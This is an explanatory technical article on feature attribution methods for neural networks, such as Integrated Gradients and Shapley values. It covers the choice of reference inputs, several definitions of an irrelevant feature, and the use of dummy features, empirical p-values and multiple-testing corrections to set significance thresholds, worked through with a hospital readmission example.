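# Null baselines and thresholds for feature attribution in neural networks

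## Attribution scores and why they need a point of comparison

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a trained neural network. They give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a number, called an attribution score, for its contribution to the output. Developers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

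Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict from 200 measurements which patients will be readmitted within a month, and an attribution method ranks the measurements. A kidney value ranks first, as expected. A drug dose that could plausibly matter ranks 15th, the ward temperature 60th, and the last digit of the patient's file number 140th. Even that digit has a small positive score. The ranking stops being meaningful somewhere before rank 140, and the user has to decide where.

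A meaningless input can score above zero without any bug in the code. *FRI* (2019), which gives a method for computing lower and upper bounds on each feature's relevance, reports that the upper bound is above zero even for a feature that is independent of the target.

### How the scores come about

A local score measures how much a feature contributed to the model's output for one example, such as how much a patient's kidney value added to that patient's predicted risk. A global score describes a feature over a whole data set and is usually the average of the absolute local scores. *RoSHAP* (2026), a paper on the stability of attributions, also builds its feature-level score from aggregated magnitudes. Local and global scores can disagree, as *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows with a normally distributed variable that has a large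 coefficient in a linear model. The variable is important globally, but its local score can be close to zero in an example where its value is near zero. A tiny local score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is noise.

The simplest of the common methods, gradient times input, multiplies the value of a feature by the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output $f$ changes when that feature changes slightly:

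$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Why multiply at all? Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with two investments and a final capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, and most of the final capital came from the first. (Ancona and colleagues call the gradient "local" and the product "global", a usage unrelated to the one above.)

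The trouble with the gradient is that it reflects only the slope at the point where the input happens to be. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, although the output would have been 0 had $x$ been 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $x'$, which stands for "feature absent", to the actual input $x$. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

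$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Scores of this kind add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among players. Applied to a network, the procedure starts from the reference input and switches the features to their real values one at a time, in random order. The score of feature $i$ is the average jump in the output at the moment when $i$ goes in. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $S$ for the features already switched, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the version with a fixed reference input as

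$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

so that $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest have their reference values.

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ shows how the methods work. At the input $(1, 3)$, its output is 1. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in $x_2$ has no effect, so gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Integrated Gradients from the reference $(0, 0)$ gives the same scores because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the path. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from 0 to their actual values. In either order, the output rises only when the second input is changed, so that input gets full credit,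 and each input scores ½ on average. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, find it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other.

If the reference input changes to $(1, 0)$, the first feature no longer differs from its reference value. Both methods that use a reference therefore give it a score of 0 and assign the entire attribution to the second feature.

| Method | Scores from reference (0, 0) | Scores from reference (1, 0) |
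|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 (uses no reference) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 |

All three formulas give a score of exactly zero to an input on which the function does not depend, but this does not remove all noise from the scores, because a network trained on finite data usually depends at least slightly on every input. In the hospital's training sample, the last digit of the file number will have correlated slightly with readmission by chance, and training leaves it with a small weight. Completeness does not remove this noise either, because it requires the scores to add up to the whole change in output, with no separate term for the part due to chance.

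Some Shapley variants don't even guarantee a score of zero for a feature the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients, using three of the ten measurements and setting the other seven coefficients to zero. A variant that fills in absent features from their correlations with the present ones still gave all seven non-zero scores, while the version with a fixed reference input gave them zero. One could defend the non-zero scores, because a feature can carry information that the model does not use, and "irrelevant" has several meanings, which Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish in *Null importance*.

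### Two things called a baseline

In papers on Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, "baseline" nearly always means the reference input $x'$, which the method needs to compute a score. A null baseline is instead a collection of scores from features, data or models that carry no signal by construction. Researchers use it after computing attribution scores, to see how large a score can get when there is no signal.

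Most of the literature on "choosing a baseline" concerns the reference input, and this choice matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With the usual all-zeros reference, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar a score of zero because its value equals the reference, even though that level would be fatal. For the same reason, with a black reference image it gives black pixels a score of zero, even where they make up the animal in the picture. Blurred images, random noise and averages over many references avoid some of these problems but introduce others.

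Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested six kinds of reference input with four attribution methods on five tabular data sets. They replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. All four methods were very sensitive to the choice of reference, two kinds of reference often struggled to beat a random control, and no kind was best in every case. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, propose a more principled choice, a point where the model's output equals the user's decision threshold. Many points can meet this condition, and Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, note that different references that are neutral for the network can lead to very different attributions.

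Even if somebody settled this question, the hospital would still not know where its ranking stops being meaningful. Suppose its network has only two inputs and has learned $f = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where $x_1$ is a real risk factor and $x_2$ is a random number whose weight of 0.1 is an accident of the training sample. For a patient with the values $(1, 3)$, the scores relative to the reference $(0, 0)$ are 2 and 0.3. If the reference is another patient, with the values $(0.9, -7)$, the scores are 0.2 and 1.0, and the random number ranks first. (All methods that use a reference input agree here, because the function is linear.) Both pairs of scores correctly describe how the output differs from the output at the reference, but neither shows that $x_2$ is noise.

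To find that out, the hospital needs scores from inputs it knows are noise. If it trained the network with fifty extra columns of random numbers and these regularly scored 0.3 or more from the reference $(0, 0)$, 0.3 would be unremarkable. These null scores must come from the same method and reference input, since a different reference would change them too.

### Cut-offs that always return something

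Without null scores, people choose a threshold by convention. *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest* (2014), on a type of model built from many decision trees, observes that a ranking of features needs a threshold to be useful, that nobody had a principled way to set one, and that researchers used heuristics. Heuristics are still in use. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) describe two common ones in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*: keeping the $k$ highest scores, or adding features from the top until they make up a chosen share of the total. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) sets its threshold 20% above the score that each feature would have if all mattered equally. It justifies this margin as a balance between sensitivity and selectivity and leaves the effect of other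 margins to future work.

Suppose we apply such rules when the 200 scores are pure noise, say the absolute values of 200 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The counts below follow from the shape of that distribution.

| Rule | Features kept out of 200, all noise |
|---|---|
| The 20 highest scores | 20 |
| The top 5% | 10 |
| At least half the maximum score | just under 30 |
| The top features that make up 80% of the total | about 100 |
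| More than 20% above the average score | about 68 |

The first two rules fix the number of features selected, regardless of the scores. A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum always selects the top-scoring feature, however small its score, and a share of the total can always be reached by adding more features. Only the last rule could in principle select nothing, and only if the scores were nearly equal, which noise scores are not. All five rules compare the scores with each other, so dividing every score by a thousand would not change how many features each rule selects. A fixed threshold for all data sets would avoid this, but the size of noise scores depends on the data and the model, and *FRI* rejects a fixed threshold because in most cases it would either let in too much noise or miss too many relevant features.

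The choice of cut-off can also affect which method looks best. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, rescaled attribution maps for 500 skin images to the range 0 to 1, cut them at three common values (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), and measured their overlap with the outline of the lesion. For Integrated Gradients, the overlap fell from 0.090 to 0.042 to 0.020 as the cut-off rose. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, ranked fourth of seven methods at the lowest cut-off and first at the highest. The lesion outline is an imperfect target, since a network may use skin outside it. Aksoy averages over 19 cut-offs, which is sensible for comparing methods but doesn't help someone with a single map decide which pixels to believe.

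Work on language models has adopted the same conventions. *ADAG* (2026), which generates descriptions of the internal parts of a language model, highlights the tokens (words or pieces of words) with high attribution scores. It compared two rules for setting the threshold and used the one that led to better descriptions. This rule takes the highest percentile at which at least $k$ different pieces of text contain a highlighted token. Because $k$ is set to 1, something is always highlighted. That may be harmless when the aim is a good description, which *ADAG* did test for, but it would be a poor way to find out whether any token mattered.

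### Two kinds of error, and the p-value

A false positive is a noise feature that the user keeps, such as the file number's last digit on the list of risk factors. A false negative is a feature that matters but that the user discards. For a given ranking, a stricter cut-off can only trade false positives for false negatives. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which keeps an exact number of a language model's internal features by the size of their attributions, describes how false negatives arise just below the cut-off, where features may be weak on their own but matter a lot in combination with features already selected.

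This would matter less if readers could spot the bad entries in an explanation themselves, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, with eight versions of the Shapley value and with no explanation. No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The study did not plant spurious features, so it doesn't show how often people are misled by them.

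The p-value measures the risk of a false positive as the probability that an input with no signal would get a score at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the feature is noise, which also depends on how many of the 200 features are noise. The p-value can't be computed from the ranking alone, because the calculation requires knowing what scores noise gets.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows why a score needs a point of comparison, though it uses differences in activation rather than attribution scores. The researchers looked for internal features of a language model that were more active on one labelled group of inputs than on another, and the largest difference was 31.55. To check whether chance could produce a difference that large, they shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged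 1.43 and none reached 31.55, which puts the p-value below 0.005. They compared the original maximum with other maxima because the largest of many noise scores is bigger than a typical one.

Ignoring that last point led to a famous false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. The hospital would make the same mistake if it kept every measurement with a p-value below 0.05, since about ten of the 200 measurements would pass even if all of them were noise.

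## What it means for an input to be irrelevant

To compute a p-value, the hospital needs scores from irrelevant inputs, but an input can add nothing to the prediction and still affect the outcome. Suppose a drug prevents readmissions only by lowering blood pressure, and the network receives both the dose and the resulting blood pressure. The dose then adds nothing to the prediction, because the blood pressure already reflects its effect, but raising the dose would still prevent readmissions.

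Raskutti and colleagues call an irrelevant feature "null" and define five senses of the word. In the table, $X_j$ is the feature in question, $X_{-j}$ is all the other features, $Y$ is the target (here, readmission) and $f$ is the model.

| A feature is | if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| functionally null | changing its value never changes the model's output | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for some $g$ and all $x$ |
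| marginally null | on its own, it carries no information about the target | $I(X_j; Y) = 0$ |
| conditionally null | it adds no information to what the other features carry | $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$ |
| risk-null | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ |
| causally null | setting it to another value would not affect the target | $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = b))$ for all $a, b$ |

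Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero exactly when two variables are independent. $R^*$ is the lowest expected error that any model in a chosen class (linear models, say) can reach, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest expected error without the feature. The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the feature's value instead of observing it.

Functional nullness is a property of the model alone. A feature can also be locally null, meaning that small changes to it around a particular input do not change the output, but it can still matter a great deal elsewhere. When Raskutti and colleagues computed gradients for images of handwritten zeros, the maps were nearly blank for the images that the network classified most confidently, because its output had levelled off there. The output still clearly depended on at least some of the image. From here on, "functionally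 null" means that the feature never changes the output anywhere.

### Where the definitions part ways

The difference between functional and conditional nullness shows up most clearly in a redundant pair, which Raskutti and colleagues construct as follows. Let $X_1$ be normally distributed, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of it, and let

$$Y = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2.$$

The hospital might have stored the same kidney value in two columns, so that $Y = X_1 = X_2$. Each feature is then conditionally null, because anyone who has one column learns nothing from the other. But the model $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ outputs 0 at $(0, 0)$ and 1 at $(2, 0)$. Changing $x_1$ alone changes the output, so $x_1$ is not functionally null, and by symmetry neither is $x_2$.

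No patient has the values $(2, 0)$. The conditional definition covers only combinations that occur, while the functional definition covers every possible input to the model. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ would give each patient the same prediction as the original model while ignoring $x_1$. No amount of data from these patients could favour one model over the other, so whether $x_1$ is functionally null depends on which one training produces. Conditional nullness also holds for only one feature at a time. The hospital can delete either column without loss, but if it deletes both because each is null, it loses everything it knew about $Y$.

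Marginal and conditional nullness can differ even when features are uncorrelated. For example, let $Y$ be 1 if two fair coins land on different sides and 0 otherwise. Each coin is marginally null, because $Y$ is 1 half the time whichever side that coin shows. Neither is conditionally null, because once one coin is known, the other determines $Y$. Someone who tested each feature separately for association with the target would discard both coins.

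Risk-based nullness depends on both the functions the chosen models can represent and the error measure. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let both $X_2$ and the target equal $X_1^2$. Given $X_1$, the feature $X_2$ adds no information, so it is conditionally null. But a linear model cannot represent the curve without $X_2$, so $X_2$ is not risk-null among linear models. Under squared error, a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes is risk-null because it does not help a model predict their average, even though it is informative.

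The drug dose from the beginning is conditionally null but not causally null. For the reverse case, imagine that nurses give frail patients a coloured wristband. If the data record frailty poorly, the colour helps to predict readmission, although swapping wristbands would change nothing. (A network that relied on the colour would have learned a shortcut.)

Raskutti and colleagues also prove that some of the definitions agree under certain conditions. Marginal and causal nullness coincide if the feature is assigned at random, as in a drug trial. Conditional and risk-based nullness coincide if the class of models contains the true relationship and the error measure rewards predicting the whole distribution of outcomes correctly. Functional and conditional nullness coincide if the features determine the target without noise, no feature is an exact function of the others, and some smoothness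 conditions hold.

In that last result, $f$ is the function that generates the target. A trained network only approximates $f$, so it can depend on inputs that $f$ ignores. The last digit of the hospital's file number is null in every sense that concerns readmission itself, but if training has left it with a small weight, it is not functionally null.

### The dummy axiom works in one direction

The guarantee that an ignored input gets a score of zero originated in game theory. A null player is one who adds nothing to any group of other players. With $v(S)$ for what a group $S$ achieves, the condition is

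$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ without } i,$$

and the Shapley value gives such a player zero. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining models, separates this null player from a dummy player, who gets a constant amount other than zero. The literature on attribution is less strict. Sundararajan and Najmi call a feature a dummy if the model's output stays the same for any two values of it, whatever the other features are, which is functional nullness. Their dummy axiom requires a score of zero for such features. The word causes some confusion, because a dummy feature in the sense of a column of random numbers carries no information about the target, while the trained network may well use it a little.

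Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because, if the output never depends on $x_i$, the gradient for $x_i$ is zero at every point between the reference input and the actual input, so the average gradient is zero. Shapley values with a fixed reference input also satisfy it, because switching such an $x_i$ to its actual value never changes the output, so the average change is zero.

The two proofs look alike because they draw on related axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the axioms to two traditions, Shapley's 1953 paper and the work on Integrated Gradients, and notes that many axioms in one have a counterpart in the other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, restate a theorem that connects the two traditions. Under this theorem, the only methods that satisfy the dummy axiom, completeness, linearity, and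 the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical scores are those that integrate the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated Gradients uses a single path, while the Shapley value is an average over several.

None of this says that a feature with a score of zero is one the model ignores. Suppose a network's predicted risk depends only on a patient's potassium level and is lowest at 4, with $f(x) = (x - 4)^2$. The reference is a patient with a level of 3 and the patient in question has a level of 5. Between 3 and 4 the slope is negative, between 4 and 5 it is positive, and the two halves cancel:

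$$(5 - 3)\int_0^1 2\,(3 + 2\alpha - 4)\,d\alpha = 2\int_0^1 (4\alpha - 2)\,d\alpha = 0.$$

Completeness gives the same answer without an integral. Potassium is the only feature, so its score must equal $f(5) - f(3) = 1 - 1 = 0$, even though the model uses nothing else.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a second axiom that seems to rule this out. If the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. But in the potassium example the outputs are equal, and real inputs usually differ from the reference in many features at once. Take a model that raises the predicted risk by 1 if a patient gets a certain drug ($x_1 = 1$), unless the patient has a certain condition ($x_2 = 1$), in which case the drug lowers the risk by 1:

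$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 2x_1x_2.$$

For a patient with the drug and the condition, the output is −1, and relative to the reference $(0, 0)$ both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients attribute all of it to the condition. The Shapley value averages the change in output from adding the drug before the condition, which is +1, and after it, which is −1, so the drug gets zero. Integrated Gradients averages the output's slope with respect to the drug along a straight path from the reference. This slope falls steadily from +1 to −1, so the drug again gets zero. But taking this patient off the drug would raise the model's output by 1.

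It is unclear how often this cancellation happens in trained networks. Raskutti and colleagues describe the same kind of cancellation for causal Shapley values and know of no work that establishes how frequent it is. Complete cancellation in every patient seems unlikely, so a global score that averages absolute values over many patients should be safer than a single local score. Even so, comparing scores with noise can only show that some are higher than noise would produce, and a low score doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature.

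### How irrelevant inputs get their scores

Irrelevant features mostly score above zero for the reason already given for the file number: training leaves them with small accidental weights. For a linear model one can work out how large these weights are. Suppose the target contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an irrelevant feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its fitted weight is then roughly the average product of the feature and the noise over the $n$ examples:

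$$\hat{w}_j \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{tj}\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the typical size of such a weight is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. Among 100 irrelevant features, the largest weight will be about 2.7 times that, near 0.09. A real feature with a true weight of 0.05 would therefore usually rank below the highest-weighted irrelevant feature. Four times as many examples would halve the irrelevant features' weights but not remove them.

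A better attribution method would not help, because the model does have the weight and the score correctly reflects it. The score is spurious only as evidence about readmission. No comparably simple formula exists for a neural network, because the amount of noise a network fits depends on its size, how long it trains and any penalty for large weights. Some penalties set weights to exactly zero, as in the diabetes model of the previous section, but most networks have no such zeros, so people measure their noise scores instead of calculating them.

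Approximating the scores can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and 200 features have $2^{200}$ subsets. Janzing and colleagues explain that KernelSHAP, a widely used program, samples some subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. If the features interact, the regression cannot match all the outputs, and with a limited sample some of the error can end up in the ignored feature's coefficient.

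Not every approximation does this. Integrated Gradients replaces its integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. Every term in that sum is zero for a functionally null feature, so its score is zero however coarse the steps are. Coarse steps can only distort the scores of features that the network uses, including those it uses by accident. Random errors in a null feature's scores do not cancel in a global score, because the global score averages absolute values. Errors of +0.1 for one patient and −0.1 for the next average to 0.1 rather than zero.

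More examples reduce the accidental weights, and more computing time reduces the sampling error. Neither helps when a method is designed to give scores to features that are merely correlated with ones the model uses.

### Credit for correlation

The Shapley variant that gave scores to the unused measurements in the diabetes model is called the conditional Shapley value. It fills in absent features with what one would expect given the present ones. The interventional Shapley value instead draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones. (Many papers call it "marginal", but it has little to do with marginal nullness.)

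Suppose a model returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and does not use the second. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a patient has $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1$ is unknown, the expected value of $x_1$ is therefore 0.8. The table gives the expected output $v$ for every set of present features.

| Features present | Conditional | Interventional |
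|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Only $x_2 = 1$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The score of $x_2$ is the average of its contribution when it enters first and its contribution when it enters second. In the conditional version this is

$$a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = 0.4,$$

and in the interventional version it is 0. The remaining $x_1 - 0.4$ goes to the first input. If $x_1$ happens to be 0.4, the only input that the model uses gets a score of zero, and the one it ignores gets all the credit.

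Janzing and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two binary features that are always equal, and they ask how it can be compatible with the null-player guarantee. It is compatible because the guarantee applies to $v$, the expected output for a set of present features, and not to the model $f$. The feature $x_2$ never changes $f$, but it changes $v$ from 0 to 0.8 when it enters first. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same explanation.

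Sundararajan and Najmi estimate the conditional version directly from the training data, by averaging the model's output over all examples that match the explained example on the features present so far. If every value in the explained example is unique, fixing any single feature leaves only that example, so the first feature to enter receives the entire score. Each feature is equally likely to enter first, so all features get the same score. A ranking of 200 measurements would be a 200-way tie, whatever the network had learned. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

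Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to credit a feature only because it correlates with one the model uses. Janzing and colleagues think it is, because an explanation should describe what would happen to the output if someone changed one input and left the others alone. The usual objection is that changing inputs independently creates impossible cases, such as a pregnant man, on which nobody has trained or tested the model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mostly uses conditional Shapley values and cites the view that they show how a model depends on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula.

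Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and give an example for each side. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the features by interventional score. This result is unsurprising, because the model was linear on the scale they used, and for a linear model the interventional score is by definition the change that comes from setting a feature to its average.

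To show where conditional scores are useful, they took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those levels plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. This would be useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, since a gene that the model dropped may still matter.

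They also fitted a model of five-year mortality without giving it the body mass index, and the conditional version still gave the index credit. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias, because a model can rely on a sensitive attribute through features correlated with it. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to an attribute it never receives. They disagree about how to interpret the score, which is evidence that the predictions are associated with the attribute but not that the model takes it as an input.

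### Matching the dummy to the claim

One therefore has to know what a method's score of zero means before choosing a null baseline. The table draws mainly on the classification by Raskutti and colleagues and describes ideal scores, without sampling error.

| Method | Kind of nullness | Does a null feature get zero? | Does zero prove nullness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | functional, near one input | yes | no |
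| Integrated Gradients | functional, along the path | yes | no |
| Shapley value, fixed reference or interventional | functional | yes | no |
| Correlation with the target | marginal | yes | no |
| Mutual information with the target | marginal | yes | yes |
| Refitting without the feature | risk-based | yes | yes |
| Shapley value of prediction error | risk-based | no | no |

Conditional Shapley values are missing because they fit none of the definitions well. In the example with the score of 0.4, $x_2$ is both functionally null and conditionally null with respect to the output, since $x_1$ alone determines the output. A feature is guaranteed a conditional Shapley value of zero only if adding it to any set of other features, including the empty set, leaves the expected output unchanged.

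The Shapley value of prediction error fails for a similar reason. It averages, over all subsets of the other features, how much adding a feature improves predictions. If $X_1$ influences the target only through $X_2$ and then $X_3$, it doesn't improve predictions once $X_3$ is known, but it still gets credit from the subsets that contain neither $X_2$ nor $X_3$. Causal Shapley values, which model the effects that features have on each other in the world, address causal nullness, again in one direction only. Knockoffs address conditional nullness, but their guarantee covers the share of errors among the selected features, not the meaning of a zero.

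These differences can change a study's conclusions, including which molecules a scientist would follow up. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to tell ductal from lobular tumours in 461 samples with 300 molecular features. Integrated Gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin because small changes in it shifted the predicted probability sharply, but knockoffs gave no evidence that the protein added information to the other features. The reverse was true of one microRNA, which hardly affected the predictions but ranked high with knockoffs. Nobody knows the right answer for these tumours, and 461 samples may be too few for knockoffs to detect a weak link, so the example does not show that either method was wrong.

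A column of random numbers is a suitable dummy if the hospital wants to test whether a measurement has any link to readmission. The column has no such link, so its score shows how high a feature can score by chance. A random column is too weak a dummy for testing whether a measurement adds information beyond the others. A noisy copy of the kidney value adds nothing once the real value is available, but it can score far above any random column because it resembles a useful feature. For this second test, the hospital needs dummies that are as correlated with the real features as the copy is.

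If the claim is only that the network uses a measurement, the hospital can change the measurement and see whether the output changes. Random columns can't serve as a null baseline for this test, because training gives them small weights, so the network uses them too.

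## From null scores to a threshold

Suppose the hospital has found 19 dummy features that suit its question, trained the network with them and computed a global score for every column. The dummies' scores are its 19 null scores. Of its 200 measurements, 20 are relevant and 180 are irrelevant in the sense that the dummies represent, though the hospital does not know which are which. It needs a rule that turns the 19 null scores into a threshold, and some idea of how many of the 180 irrelevant measurements will score above it.

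### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The simplest rule sets the threshold a few standard deviations, often two or three, above the mean of the null scores. How many irrelevant features pass depends on the shape of the distribution of the noise scores. The table assumes three standard deviations.

| Shape of the noise scores | Share above the threshold | Irrelevant features that pass, out of 180 |
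|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13% | 0.2 |
| Absolute value of a normal variable | 0.9% | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 3.3 |

Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, up to $1/(1+k^2)$ of noise scores can lie more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. For $k = 3$ that is 10%, or 18 of the 180 features. These figures also assume that the hospital knows the true mean and standard deviation. With 19 normally distributed scores, its estimate of the standard deviation will typically be off by about a sixth.

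The rule's one advantage is that it can extrapolate. If noise scores are normal, a measurement six standard deviations above the mean has a p-value of about one in a billion, and the rule can produce that value from only 19 dummies. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect normality in some cases. It constructs a statistic for each feature of a deep network and proves that, for irrelevant features, the statistic approaches a normal distribution as the number of features grows. The result covers networks of any depth and width, including ones with convolutions or attention, but it can't account for specific patterns of correlation between features, which are common in hospital measurements.

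### Counting ranks instead

Using only the order of the scores avoids assumptions about the shape of their distribution. If nothing distinguishes an irrelevant measurement from the 19 dummies, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the measurement scores higher than all the dummies with probability 1/20. In general, an irrelevant feature's score exceeds the $r$-th largest of $K$ null scores with probability $r/(K+1)$.

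The maximum of 19 null scores is therefore a threshold with a 5% false positive rate for each irrelevant feature. It is also the right choice for the 95th percentile of the null distribution. The default percentile function in most software would instead place the 95th percentile of 19 scores just above the second largest, and nearly 10% of irrelevant features would exceed that threshold.

The empirical p-value expresses the same count as a probability. For a feature with score $a$ and null scores $b_1, \dots, b_K$, it is

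$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : b_i \ge a\}}{K + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the feature's own score among the $K+1$ scores. Without it, a measurement that scores higher than all 19 dummies would have a p-value of zero, even though noise would score that high one time in 20. For the same reason, the earlier test with 200 label shuffles could not have given a p-value below 1/201, however large the observed difference.

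All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that an irrelevant measurement is as likely as any dummy to take any given rank. Suppose instead that irrelevant measurements tend to get scores twice as large as the dummies do, perhaps because the dummies are independent random numbers and the measurements are not. If the scores are absolute values of normal variables, an irrelevant measurement then outscores all 19 dummies about 30% of the time, and more than 50 of the 180 pass. Adding more dummies of the same kind does not fix this. With 999 dummies the rate falls to about 9%, but the formula gives 0.1%, so the actual rate is now about 90 times the stated one.

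### Two hundred tests at once

Even when exchangeability holds, a 5% false positive rate lets in $180 \times 1/20 = 9$ irrelevant measurements on average. If all 20 relevant ones also pass, nearly a third of the measurements on the hospital's list are irrelevant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the salmon's problem in the language model BERT. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and correlates components of the network's internal activity with whether each review was positive. Several components have p-values below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing. The paper deliberately does not correct for the number of tests, and says these correlations would probably not survive a correction.

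The oldest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the hospital would keep only measurements with a p-value of at most $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. With 19 dummies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so no measurement could pass. The hospital would need at least 3,999 dummies for any measurement to pass.

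That is a strict standard for a list of leads that someone will check anyway. The false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient, since it limits only the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, keeps this rate below a chosen level $\alpha$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

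$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m},$$

and selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that at most about $m \times p_{(k)}$ irrelevant features have p-values as small as $p_{(k)}$. If that number is no more than a tenth of the $k$ features selected, the share of mistakes should be about 10% or less.

For 200 measurements and $\alpha = 10\%$, the condition is $p_{(k)} \le 0.0005\,k$. With 19 dummies the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so the procedure selects nothing unless at least 100 measurements have that p-value. (The one exception is when all 200 p-values are 0.1 or less, and it then selects everything.) Only 20 measurements are relevant, so at least 80 irrelevant ones would have to outscore every dummy, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. The hospital will almost certainly get an empty list, however high its 20 relevant measurements score.

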